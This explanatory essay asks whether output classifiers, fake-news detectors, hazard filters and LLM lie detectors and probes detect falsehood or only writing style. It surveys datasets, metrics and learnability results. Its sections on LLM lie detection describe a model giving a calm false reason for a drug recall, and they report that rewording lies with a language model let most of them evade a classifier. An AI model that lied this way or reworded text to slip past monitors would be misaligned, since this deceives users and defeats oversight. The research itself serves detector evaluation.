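# Can output classifiers detect falsehood, or only the style of falsehood?

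## What output classifiers are asked to detect

An output classifier is a program that reads a finished text and gives it a score or a label, such as "false" or "safe". Researchers build these programs to find fake news. Companies also place them between a language model and its users, where they can block, flag or rewrite what the model wrote. One hope is that they can catch falsehood, meaning statements that do not match the facts. But every text also has a style, which includes its tone, wording, length, format and phrases about sources. A classifier that catches false texts well might be responding to the falsehood or to the style that false texts usually have.

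The claim that a person standing on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye is false however it is worded. A tabloid might print, "UNREAL! Stand on the MOON and you can STILL see China's Great Wall with your own eyes!" A news agency would write, "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the surface of the Moon." A classifier that detects falsehood should flag both versions with about the same score. If it detects only tabloid style, it will flag the first version for its capitals and pass the second, and it will also flag true sentences written in the same style as the first.

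If all the false articles in a test are written in a sensational style and none of the true ones are, a detector of falsehood and a detector of that style will score the same. Only texts that break the pattern can separate them. To make such texts, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had a language model rewrite whole fake news articles in the style of CNN and whole real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They then ran 13 detectors on the results.

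### How a classifier comes to use style

Training starts from a collection of texts with labels. In the set-up that Wu and colleagues describe, each article carries one of two labels, real or fake. A pre-trained language model turns the article into a list of numbers, and a small network on top turns that list into two scores, one for each label. A loss function then measures how far the scores are from the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. That comes to 0.11 if the classifier gave it 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Training adjusts the classifier to bring down the average loss over all N examples,

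(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its label and f the classifier. Nothing in this sum depends on the reason for a prediction. Any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label true.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are nearly three times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86), though many sentences with "never" in them don't contradict anything.

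A classifier may not have learned a correlation that exists in its training data. To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit a suspected pattern out of the text while keeping the relation between the sentences, and then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten patterns, BERT (a standard language model for such work) relied on nine, and RoBERTa, a close variant, relied on six. On sentiment classification, the same procedure found no pattern that the classifier relied on. So bias in a dataset is not enough to show that a classifier trained on it is a style detector.

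### Why style looked like a good clue

Style would be more than a shortcut if inventing things changed how people write, and psychologists have a reason to think it does. The Undeutsch hypothesis, named after the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, holds that accounts of events a person lived through differ in quality from invented ones. It grew out of work on the credibility of child witnesses in Swedish and German trials for sexual offences, from the 1960s onwards. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* describes a good account as one that is vivid, ties what happened to a time, a place and the witness's routine, and fits it into a chain of events. In the late 1980s psychologists turned the hypothesis into a list of 19 criteria, which German courts use.

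*The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* proposes that liars, who have no memory of the episode, have to build the story from a script, a general idea of how such events go. They include times and places because a story without them would look incomplete, but in less detail than truth-tellers do. They should rarely include a complication that breaks the script. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trace automated lie detection back to this idea and cite a meta-analysis in which trained classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy.

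Fake-news researchers then borrowed this hypothesis. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) gives it as the reason for measuring word frequencies, grammar and sentiment, but notes that most such theories concern deception or clickbait rather than fake news itself. The hypothesis seems to fit news even less well than that suggests, because it is about a witness who either lived through an event or did not, and a reporter with a true story usually did not live through it either. A language model has no memory of living through any event, so missing memories cannot be what separates its false sentences from its true ones. The two might still read differently for some other reason.

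Early results on detecting fake news by style were mixed. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) found that style could distinguish hyperpartisan news from mainstream news, and satire from both, but that style alone could not identify fake news. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) described patterns of style that distinguish fake news, but warned that writers of fake news can change their style once detectors depend on it.

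### Four things a flag can mean

People use "false", "lie", "hallucination" and "AI-written" loosely, which causes a lot of confusion about detectors. Between them, detectors target at least four different things.

**A false statement** does not match the facts, whoever made it and whatever they believed. The sentence about the Great Wall is false even if an honest schoolteacher says it.

**A lie** depends on what the speaker believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher Don Fallis's definition, on which an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". A lie in this sense can be true. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and answers "Canberra" to mislead a tourist, has lied despite giving the right answer. A model can also say something false without lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating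 a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a model that gets an event wrong because its training data stopped too early. A hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model produces as if it were correct, need not be a lie either.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, count a reply as a lie only if it is false and the model knows it. To find out what the model "believes", they ask it a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and look for a contradiction. A second model with access to the correct answers then removes doubtful cases, a step that changed about a quarter of the labels. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. When asked the reason for the recall, it says an inspection found a packaging defect.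 The reply is calm and specific, and nothing in its tone shows that it is a lie.

Even that example is open to dispute, because a model in such a scenario may be treating the prompt as fiction, as Smith and colleagues point out. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any statement that contradicts the answer the model consistently gives as its ordinary assistant self, even if the statement fits the character the model is playing. This definition is sensible for safety, since the user reads the same false sentence either way, but it means that two "lie detectors" may have learned from different kinds of examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that a proper test needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that many earlier test models fail this requirement.

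**An unsupported statement** has no basis in a supplied document. A statement that does have one is usually called grounded. IBM's documentation for Granite Guardian, a family of filters, gives the example of a document about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. According to the document, Jonas Mekas first showed the film on July 16, 1964, and was born on December 24, 1922. The model's answer gives Mekas's birth date as the date of the showing, so it is both unsupported and false. If the answer had added that Warhol was born in Pittsburgh, that statement would have been true but unsupported, because the document doesn't mention it. If the document had misprinted the year of the showing as 1946, an answer that repeated the misprint would have been grounded but false.

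**A machine-written text** is one that a language model produced, whether or not it is true. It could be a correct bus timetable, while the sentence about the Great Wall could have been written by a person. Machine wording can also make lies look more honest to a classifier. When Pfründer and colleagues had a language model reword lies that a classifier had confidently caught, most of them then passed as truthful. Conversely, if a test set's harmful samples all come from one model, a filter could score well by recognising that model's style. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) paraphrased the machine-written test samples in *BELLS-O* to suppress such traces.

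### The filters and what each one sees

A filter can only use what its developer feeds it, and this varies more than the names suggest.

| Filter | What it receives | What a flag is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-news classifier | The article; in some versions also user comments or sharing patterns | The article is fake |
| Hazard classifier | The user's message and the model's answer | The answer falls under a listed kind of harm |
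| Hallucination detector | The answer, often with the question or some reference material | The model made something up |
| Groundedness check | The answer and a supplied document | The document does not support the answer |
| Lie detector | The conversation; in some versions also the model's written reasoning or its word probabilities | The model contradicts what it believes |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Whatever its training labels marked, such as falsehood or lying |

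Readers can easily mistake a hazard classifier's "safe" label for "true". Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a typical hazard classifier. Its model card, which NVIDIA hosts, lists 14 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. Nearly all of them are defined by topic or by what the answer encourages. Only two are directly about falsity: defamation, which covers answers that are "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation, and elections, which covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems and voting. Specialized advice comes close, since it includes answers that call dangerous things safe.

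Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows the classifier's template. The classifier receives the list of categories, the user's message and the model's answer, and it returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The template has no slot for search results or a reference text, so the classifier must rely on facts from its training to judge whether an answer is false. In the model card, Meta acknowledges that detecting violations involving defamation, intellectual property and elections may need up-to-date factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter a lot.

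Under these rules, a classifier should label both versions of the Great Wall sentence "safe", because they defame nobody and have nothing to do with voting. It should label a wrong polling date "unsafe" in either style, provided it has the correct date.

Other hazard classifiers have less to do with truth. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists 13 categories, all forms of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content or violence, and none mentions falsehood. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 sets of safety categories and coded all 14 of Llama Guard's categories as descriptions of the response itself. A lie depends on what the speaker believes, so it does not fit naturally among categories that describe the response itself. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 supervision systems but did not check whether the harmful answers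 in their test set were factually correct. They write that the systems' job is "to classify harmful intent and content type, not to audit factual accuracy".

Groundedness checks and some hallucination detectors have an easier task because they have something to compare the answer with. In another of IBM's examples, a model has to fetch comments on a video with a tool that requires a field called "aweme_id". The model fills in "video_id" instead, and the filter flags the call as a hallucination. The filter needs no information about the world beyond the tool's description to do this.

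*Did you lie?* covers four lie detectors: a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, two probes, and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations instead of its text, so in principle it could detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text. But like other classifiers, probes learn from labelled examples and can pick up shortcuts. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes track whether the model is following instructions, or how likely its answer is, rather than truth.

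### How researchers score detectors

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are false, and recall, the share of false texts that the detector flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose that 20 of 100 articles are false, and a detector flags 25, of which 15 are false. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 score 0.67. A program that flags every article would also score 0.67 on a collection where half the articles are false, so F1 scores from collections with different shares of false texts are hard to compare.

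AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (here a false text) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a text, which is why Hopkins and colleagues prefer it to accuracy for poorly calibrated detectors. Calibration is how closely a detector's confidence matches how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it gives an 80% chance of being false are false.

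A guardrail needs a threshold, however, and a classifier can have a decent AUROC even when its threshold is useless. After a language model reworded the text, the classifier that Pfründer and colleagues attacked still had an AUROC of 0.77 but caught only 9% of the lies. The rewording had shifted nearly all the scores towards "truthful", though truths still tended to score higher than lies.

Neither number shows what a detector has learned, so researchers also test on held-out types, which are kinds of example absent from training. The lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each probe on further types of lie to see whether it detects lying in general or only the type it was trained on. Hopkins and colleagues trained on half of their lie types and tested on the other half. A detector that had only learned what flattery looks like should do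 well on flattering lies and poorly on a model that pretends to be bad at chess. Success on a held-out type is better evidence that a detector has learned to detect lying, but it isn't conclusive, because two types of lie can share a style.

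## What can be told about truth from text alone

The sentence "The bridge reopened on Tuesday" is true if the bridge did reopen on Tuesday and false if the repairs overran, but the text is identical in both cases. An output classifier's score depends only on the text, so it will give the sentence the same label in both cases and be wrong in one of them, however much it is trained. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) gives a real example, "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won Wimbledon in 2019.

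Classifiers given only the text still beat chance on many collections. They can do so with knowledge stored during training (a classifier may have learned how far away the Moon is) or with shortcuts. Schuster and colleagues tried to separate the two on FEVER, a collection of claims to be checked against Wikipedia passages. They trained BERT on the claims without any passages, and it chose the correct label from "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" 61.7% of the time. Always giving the same label would score 33.3%. One shortcut was negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" were in claims labelled "refuted", because the people who altered claims to make false ones often just negated them.

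A simpler classifier scored 57.3% when it started from word vectors learned from a large body of text, which carry some information about the world, and 54.1% when it started from random vectors. So most of its advantage over 33.3% did not depend on the knowledge in the vectors. Word vectors hold far less knowledge than a current language model, though, so the balance could be quite different for a classifier built on one.

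Stored knowledge can also be out of date, and it comes from text that contains mistakes. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave 59% of the probability to the correct solution, where 50% would mean no preference. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. Models did favor correct solutions over a false rule of another design, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. The models were tiny and the data artificial, but the result is a bit worrying for fact-checking because popular misconceptions tend to be consistent.

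### Separating the claim from the style

Suppose that a text consists of a claim c and a style s. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is false:

P(false | c, s) = P(s | false, c) × P(false | c) / P(s | c).

The same formula holds with "true" in place of "false". Dividing one by the other cancels P(s | c) and leaves

odds of false given c and s = odds of false given c × P(s | false, c) / P(s | true, c).

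The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The first factor on the right depends only on the claim. For the bridge, it reflects how often such announcements turn out to be false. The second factor, the style ratio, is how common the style is when the claim is false divided by how common it is when the claim is true. If the style is equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the style doesn't change the odds.

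Suppose a claim is as likely to be false as true, and that 80% of false articles but only 10% of true ones are sensational. If an article making the claim is sensational, the odds that it is false are 80% / 10%, or 8, which is a probability of 89%. If the article is sober, the odds are 20% / 90%, or 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. Rewriting the sensational article in a sober style therefore lowers the probability from 89% to 18%, even though the facts are the same. The same rewrite hardly matters if the classifier already has strong evidence that the claim is false. Style has the most influence when the classifier has little other evidence, as with a great deal of ordinary news.

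Style is real evidence while the ratio of 8 holds. A forecaster who ignored it would do worse, but it is evidence only about writers' habits.

Changing a sentence's style can also change its claim. Adding "according to the city's engineers" to "the bridge reopened on Tuesday" is a stylistic change, but it also adds a claim about the engineers. Changing "reopened" to "may have reopened" makes the tone more careful and the claim weaker. Researchers who restyle articles for an experiment have to check that they haven't added or weakened claims in this way.

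### How accuracy can fall below chance

With the same proportions as before, the rule "sensational means false" flags 400 of 500 false articles and passes 450 of 500 true ones, so it classifies 850 of the 1,000 correctly. Someone then rewrites every false article in a sober style, and afterwards rewrites every true article in a sensational one.

| Articles | False articles flagged | True articles passed | Accuracy |
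|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 85% |
| All false ones sober | 0 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 45% |
| All true ones sensational too | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0% |

The rule can score below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because it still responds to something that correlates with the label, but now in the wrong direction. At 0%, it separates true from false perfectly but swaps the labels. A detector that had lost its signal would drift towards 50%, so a score well below that on a balanced collection suggests a shortcut that the rewriting has reversed. Experimenters have measured such scores with real detectors.

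Even if nobody rewrites anything, most of the rule's flags can be wrong when falsehoods are rare. Half the articles in the example are false, but a guardrail may work where the share is much lower. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are false and that the original rates still hold. Of 100,000 outputs, the rule flags 800 of the 1,000 false ones and 9,900 of the 99,000 true ones, so only about 7.5% of its flags are right. Its accuracy rises to 89.9%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99%. For half of its flags to be right, while still catching 80% of the falsehoods, the rule could flag only about 0.8% of the true outputs instead of 10%. The same arithmetic applies to a detector that ignores style entirely.

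### The crossed test

A crossed test varies truth and style independently. Each claim has a true version and a false version, and each version is written in a sensational and a non-sensational style, which makes four groups of equal size. The rule "sensational means false" scores exactly 50% because it flags both sensational groups, one of which is true, whereas a perfect detector of falsehood would flag the two false groups.

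Most real detectors probably respond to both falsehood and style, and comparing flag rates across the four groups shows how much each matters. For example, a detector might flag 90% of the sensational false texts, 60% of the sober false ones, 50% of the sensational true ones and 10% of the sober true ones. On average it flags 75% of false texts and 30% of true ones, so falsehood raises the flag rate by 45 points. It flags 70% of sensational texts and 35% of sober ones, so sensational style raises the rate by 35 points. Its overall accuracy of 72.5% would not show that it responds to both.

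Restyling a text without changing its facts shows whether style affects a filter's score, but a filter that never flags anything would also pass this test, so the experimenter also has to change the facts while keeping the style. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite all four groups (true and false text in each style). Otherwise, the filter could use signs of machine-written prose as a shortcut.

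Schuster and colleagues built a related crossed test that varied the evidence instead of the style. The claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" appears once with a passage that places him at Plato's Academy, and once with an invented passage in which he never visited the city. The right label is "supported" for the first and "refuted" for the second, so a classifier that sees only the claim must score 50%. Across the test's 956 pairs, the leading FEVER system scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on the original collection. That system did receive the passages, so a classifier may not check a claim against evidence even when it has the evidence. The original test had hidden this because classifiers can score well on it without checking. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa reached 79.1% from FEVER claims alone when the only labels were "supported"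 and "refuted", and 92.2% with the evidence.

### What a detector can learn from examples

If style is unreliable, a detector might instead learn what is true from enough examples of true statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a detector could do this in principle, given unlimited computing power. Its model represents statements without any style.

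Hallucination detection can be modelled as a game between a detector and an adversary. The game starts with a list of possible worlds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each represented by the set of statements true in it. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the actual world. It also picks a set G, which contains everything a language model might output. At each step the adversary reveals one statement from K, and it must eventually reveal them all. The detector may ask finitely many questions of the form "is this statement in Lᵢ?" or "is this statement in G?", but it may not ask whether a statement is in K. It then guesses whether G contains anything false. The detector wins if all its guesses are right from some step onwards. Each guess is about the language model as a whole, so one false statement anywhere in G counts as hallucination.

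Karbasi and colleagues prove that a winning detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some algorithm can work out K from the same examples. An algorithm that has found K can detect hallucination by searching a growing list of statements for one that is in G but not in K. To prove the converse, they use a detector to build the algorithm. The algorithm discards each candidate world that lacks a statement already revealed. The wrong candidates that remain contain all of K and something extra, so the algorithm gives each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually reports the oversized candidates as hallucinating, and the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is K.

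Working out K is the older problem of language identification, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is solvable exactly when each world L on the list has a finite "tell-tale" set of statements that no listed world forming a proper part of L contains in full. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that this condition fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are among the simplest patterns in computer science.

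A version of the bridge example shows why. Suppose the only statements are "The bridge was open on day 1", "The bridge was open on day 2" and so on, and a language model outputs all of them. In one world the bridge is open every day. In each of the others, it closes for good after some day. The adversary repeats "open on day 1" until the detector reports a hallucination, then does the same with day 2, and so on. If the detector always ends up reporting a hallucination, the adversary eventually shows that the bridge was open on every day, so the model's statements were all true and the detector was wrong infinitely often. If the detector stops reporting hallucinations at some point, the adversary stays on that day forever, and the detector is wrong in the world where the bridge then closed.

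The argument requires one world's true statements to be a proper subset of another's. It would fail if "The bridge was closed on day 6" were also among the statements, because that true sentence would contradict the model's false one. If, for each statement, every world contained either it or its negation, no world could be a proper subset of another. Angluin's condition would then hold automatically, and true examples would be enough. The impossibility therefore comes from examples that leave out negations and isn't a general fact about truth. But real text does leave out most negations; newspapers, for example, rarely list the days on which a bridge did not reopen.

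The second theorem shows that a winning detector exists for every countable list of worlds if the adversary must go through all statements, true and false, and label each one correctly. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The proof gives less support than they suggest, because its detector only waits for a statement in G to be labelled false and reports a hallucination from then on. It never generalises from labelled errors to new ones, which a useful classifier has to do. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors would be enough and what happens if some labels are wrong. Lies are even harder to label than errors, since a transcript alone is often not enough to determine what a model believes, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes.

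Contradictions between texts are a weaker signal than labels. If two newspapers contradict each other about the bridge, a reader knows that one of them is wrong but not which. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* that such pairs are less informative than true statements when the data contain no mistakes. When there are mistakes, pairs can be more informative. For some collections of possible targets, a learner can identify the target from pairs despite any finite number of bad ones, but no learner can do so from supposedly true statements if even one is false.

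All these theorems concern success "in the limit", so they leave out most of what a guardrail's operator would want to know. A successful detector makes only finitely many mistakes, but there is no bound on how many it makes or how long they continue. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) adds that a learner can reach the right answer without knowing that it has. The impossibility result rules out only a detector that is eventually always right about whether a model ever errs, so a filter that catches 95% of false sentences could still exist. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier task of telling whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar change to the theory of generating text. It shows that for some collections, no generator can eventually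 stop making errors, but one can make them ever more rarely.

### Classifying statements and generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, do work with error rates. They connect two tasks: generating valid statements, and answering the question "Is it valid?" about statements that someone else supplies. Let V be the set of valid plausible texts and E the set of plausible errors. The classification test draws half its examples from the model's training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

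err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate on the classification test. The last term, δ, measures calibration at that one threshold as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss.

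The factor of 2 comes from comparing the weight of each mistake in the two tasks. An invalid text above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid texts below the threshold also count as mistakes in the test. A calibrated model must give the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Few of the possible texts are valid, so most of that probability has to go to invalid texts.

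Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday never appears in the training data. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a calibrated model that can't answer "I don't know" can do no better than spread its guesses evenly. Every date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives a bound of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

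A separate classifier trained on the same data would have no more information than the model about a birthday missing from that data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* (2026), contrasts such facts with grammar, spelling and politeness, which follow patterns that a model can learn. The model's invented birthdays will be as well spelled and polite as its correct ones, so unless it words its guesses differently, the style ratio for them is close to 1 and a filter that relies on style will do little to catch them.

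The inequality implies that a model that classifies poorly will also generate poorly, but a model that classifies well may still generate errors, and a filter could catch some of them. Real filters also have a harder task than the theorem's, because a model's own errors are ones to which it assigned high probability, not random draws from E. The argument for a small δ applies to pretrained models, and later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

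Their framework also sets aside errors that depend on context outside the conversation. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A reader can't detect the mistake from the question and answer alone.

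## Studies of existing collections of lies and fake news

Most of the evidence on whether false texts read differently from true ones comes from collections already labelled as true or false. Researchers compare the true texts with the false ones, or train a classifier on one part of a collection and test it on another. They don't vary truth and style separately, so the results are correlations. The oldest studies concern people who lie about their own lives, the setting the Undeutsch hypothesis was made for.

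### Weak cues and poor human judges

A cue to deception is anything in a person's behaviour or speech that might differ between lies and truths. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. Liars held more back, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their stories also had fewer ordinary imperfections and fewer unusual details, which fits the idea that liars work from a script. But many cues had only a weak link to lying, or no detectable link. Cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, especially if their identity was at stake rather than money.

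Human judges are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 people who made these judgments in real time, without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, and judged 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths to be lies.

### What classifiers add

A classifier can combine many weak cues. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies this way from text alone. Across 3,653 models on 97 datasets, the average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), which is the figure Pfründer and colleagues cite. It assumes that half the statements are lies, so guessing would score 50%. By comparison, single cues that a program extracts by counting words reach about 55%,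 and experts who code statements by hand reach about 70%.

Loconte and colleagues describe a ceiling of 70–75% accuracy because quite different methods reach similar levels. "Ceiling" may be too strong a word for an average, especially one that depends so much on how researchers collected the lies. The table lists some of the differences in predicted accuracy when a study's other features are held constant.

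| Feature of the study | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online experiment | Offline experiment | +18.5 |
| Experimenters assigned people to lie but could not verify each statement | Verifiable statements | +5.7 |
| Researchers inferred lies from indirect evidence, such as court decisions | Verifiable statements | −5.2 |
| Fine-tuned language model such as BERT | Older statistical model | +3.5 |
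| Large language model, mostly used by prompting | Older statistical model | −1.2 |
| Test on a different dataset | Cross-validation within one dataset | −4.7 |

The data make the largest difference, and newer classifiers have added little. The review covers work published up to the end of 2025, so it doesn't include the strongest current language models. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, for instance because the participant was describing an object or had taken part in a mock crime. In another 110, experimenters told people to lie or tell the truth but had little control over what they made up. People told to lie can reuse something that happened to them, and truthful accounts can contain invented details.

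Most of the reports also studied entirely invented stories, whereas everyday lies are more often part of an otherwise true account. A classifier for everyday lies would have to find the one false part, which is presumably harder than recognising a complete fabrication.

The models performed poorly with unequal classes. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, their accuracy averaged 83.6%, whereas always choosing the larger class would have given 90%.

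### From one kind of lie to another

Only about 24% of the models in the review were tested on an independent dataset. The loss of 4.7 points on those datasets may be misleadingly small, because it compares different models from different studies and because researchers may well choose a second dataset that resembles the first. Testing the same model on several collections measures the loss more directly.

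Pfründer and colleagues did this when choosing a classifier to attack. They trained four language models, all BERT or close relatives, on Hippocorpus, a collection of personal stories. Some of its writers recalled a memorable event, and others invented a story from a short summary of such an event. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Test collection | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
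| Personal stories (unseen part of Hippocorpus) | 0.76–0.79 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.51–0.58 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Opinions | 0.50–0.52 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Statements about intentions | 0.55–0.59 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Court testimony | 0.54–0.60 | 0.55–0.61 |

Each of the new collections is close to balanced, so the models had lost most of their advantage over guessing. BERT flagged 94% of the truthful opinions as lies, but only 29% of the lies about intentions. Its score evidently depended more on the kind of text than on whether the writer was lying. All four models learned from a single collection, and a more varied one might have prepared them better. Still, Loconte and colleagues mention earlier studies in which accuracy also fell to chance, for example when a detector trained on opinions was tested on intentions.

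Even the unseen part of the same collection is sometimes a poor test. The most popular material in this field is a set of hotel reviews called Deceptive Opinion Spam, which 74 of the 289 reports used. Its builders took the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by telling hotel guests from paid workers, so its score doesn't show whether it has learned anything about lying.

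### Who labels fake news

Loconte and colleagues excluded fake news because they considered it a separate field, so their average does not apply to it. Fake news researchers have much the same problem with where their texts come from.

The text of some fake news gives no sign that it is false. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the linguist Maite Taboada discusses a story about an environmental activist who tried to hug a great white shark and lost an arm. The story gives his name, his age, his home town and the distance from Perth, and it follows the usual form of a news report. The fact-checking site Snopes exposed it by looking outside the text, at the website it came from and at the photograph, which belonged to a report about a man whose arm was bitten off by an alligator.

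On average, though, fake and factual articles do differ. Taboada's group collected about 3,000 articles from fact-checking organisations. The fake ones tended to be shorter, with more adverbs, more negative words and more words about sex, death and anxiety. The factual ones had more apostrophes, perhaps because their writers preferred "don't" to "do not", which is a reason not to assume that informal writing is a sign of fakery.

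Checking articles individually is slow, and the builders of larger collections often take the label from the publisher instead. Four collections recur in experiments on fake-news detectors:

| Collection | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Political news | Fact-checkers' verdicts on individual stories |
| GossipCop | Mostly celebrity news | Fact-checkers' ratings for fake stories; a trusted outlet for real ones |
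| LUN | Satire, hoaxes, propaganda and trusted news | The publisher |
| WELFake | About 72,000 articles from four earlier collections | The labels of those collections, largely based on the publisher |

PolitiFact and GossipCop are the political and entertainment parts of a larger collection, FakeNewsNet, and are named after two fact-checking sites. The GossipCop site rated celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and FakeNewsNet counts those rated below 5 as fake. The real stories in the entertainment part come from E! Online, an entertainment site whose articles were all assumed to be true. In LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), an article counts as satire because *The Onion* published it. WELFake gets more than half its articles from a collection called ISOT, in which every true article comes from the news agency Reuters.

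Suppose a collection contains 100 articles from each of ten outlets, five reliable and five unreliable, and each article is labelled by its outlet's reliability. If a researcher puts a random fifth of the articles in the test set, the classifier will have trained on about 80 articles from every outlet. It can then score 100% by recognising ten house styles, without assessing any claims. If the researcher instead splits by publisher, testing on two outlets kept entirely out of training, the classifier can't rely on having seen those outlets before. It may still benefit from other shortcuts, such as a style that unreliable outlets share.

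Publisher labels are also wrong for some articles, since they mark a correct weather forecast on a hoax site as fake and a news agency's mistake as real. The labels differ between lists of unreliable sites too. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) cites a study of news about the 2016 US election in which the share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on the list used.

### Partisanship and topic

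*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* was an early study that avoided the worst of these problems. Its articles came from nine publishers, journalists at BuzzFeed had checked them individually, and the researchers never tested a classifier on a publisher it had trained on. Lai (2026) recounts in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* that style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 score of 0.78, but fake from real news with only 0.46. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the share of positive cases differs between the tasks. The result is also dated, because the researchers used hand-chosen features that capture far less than a current language model does. Still, one would expect this result if partisanship affects how people write more than inaccuracy does.

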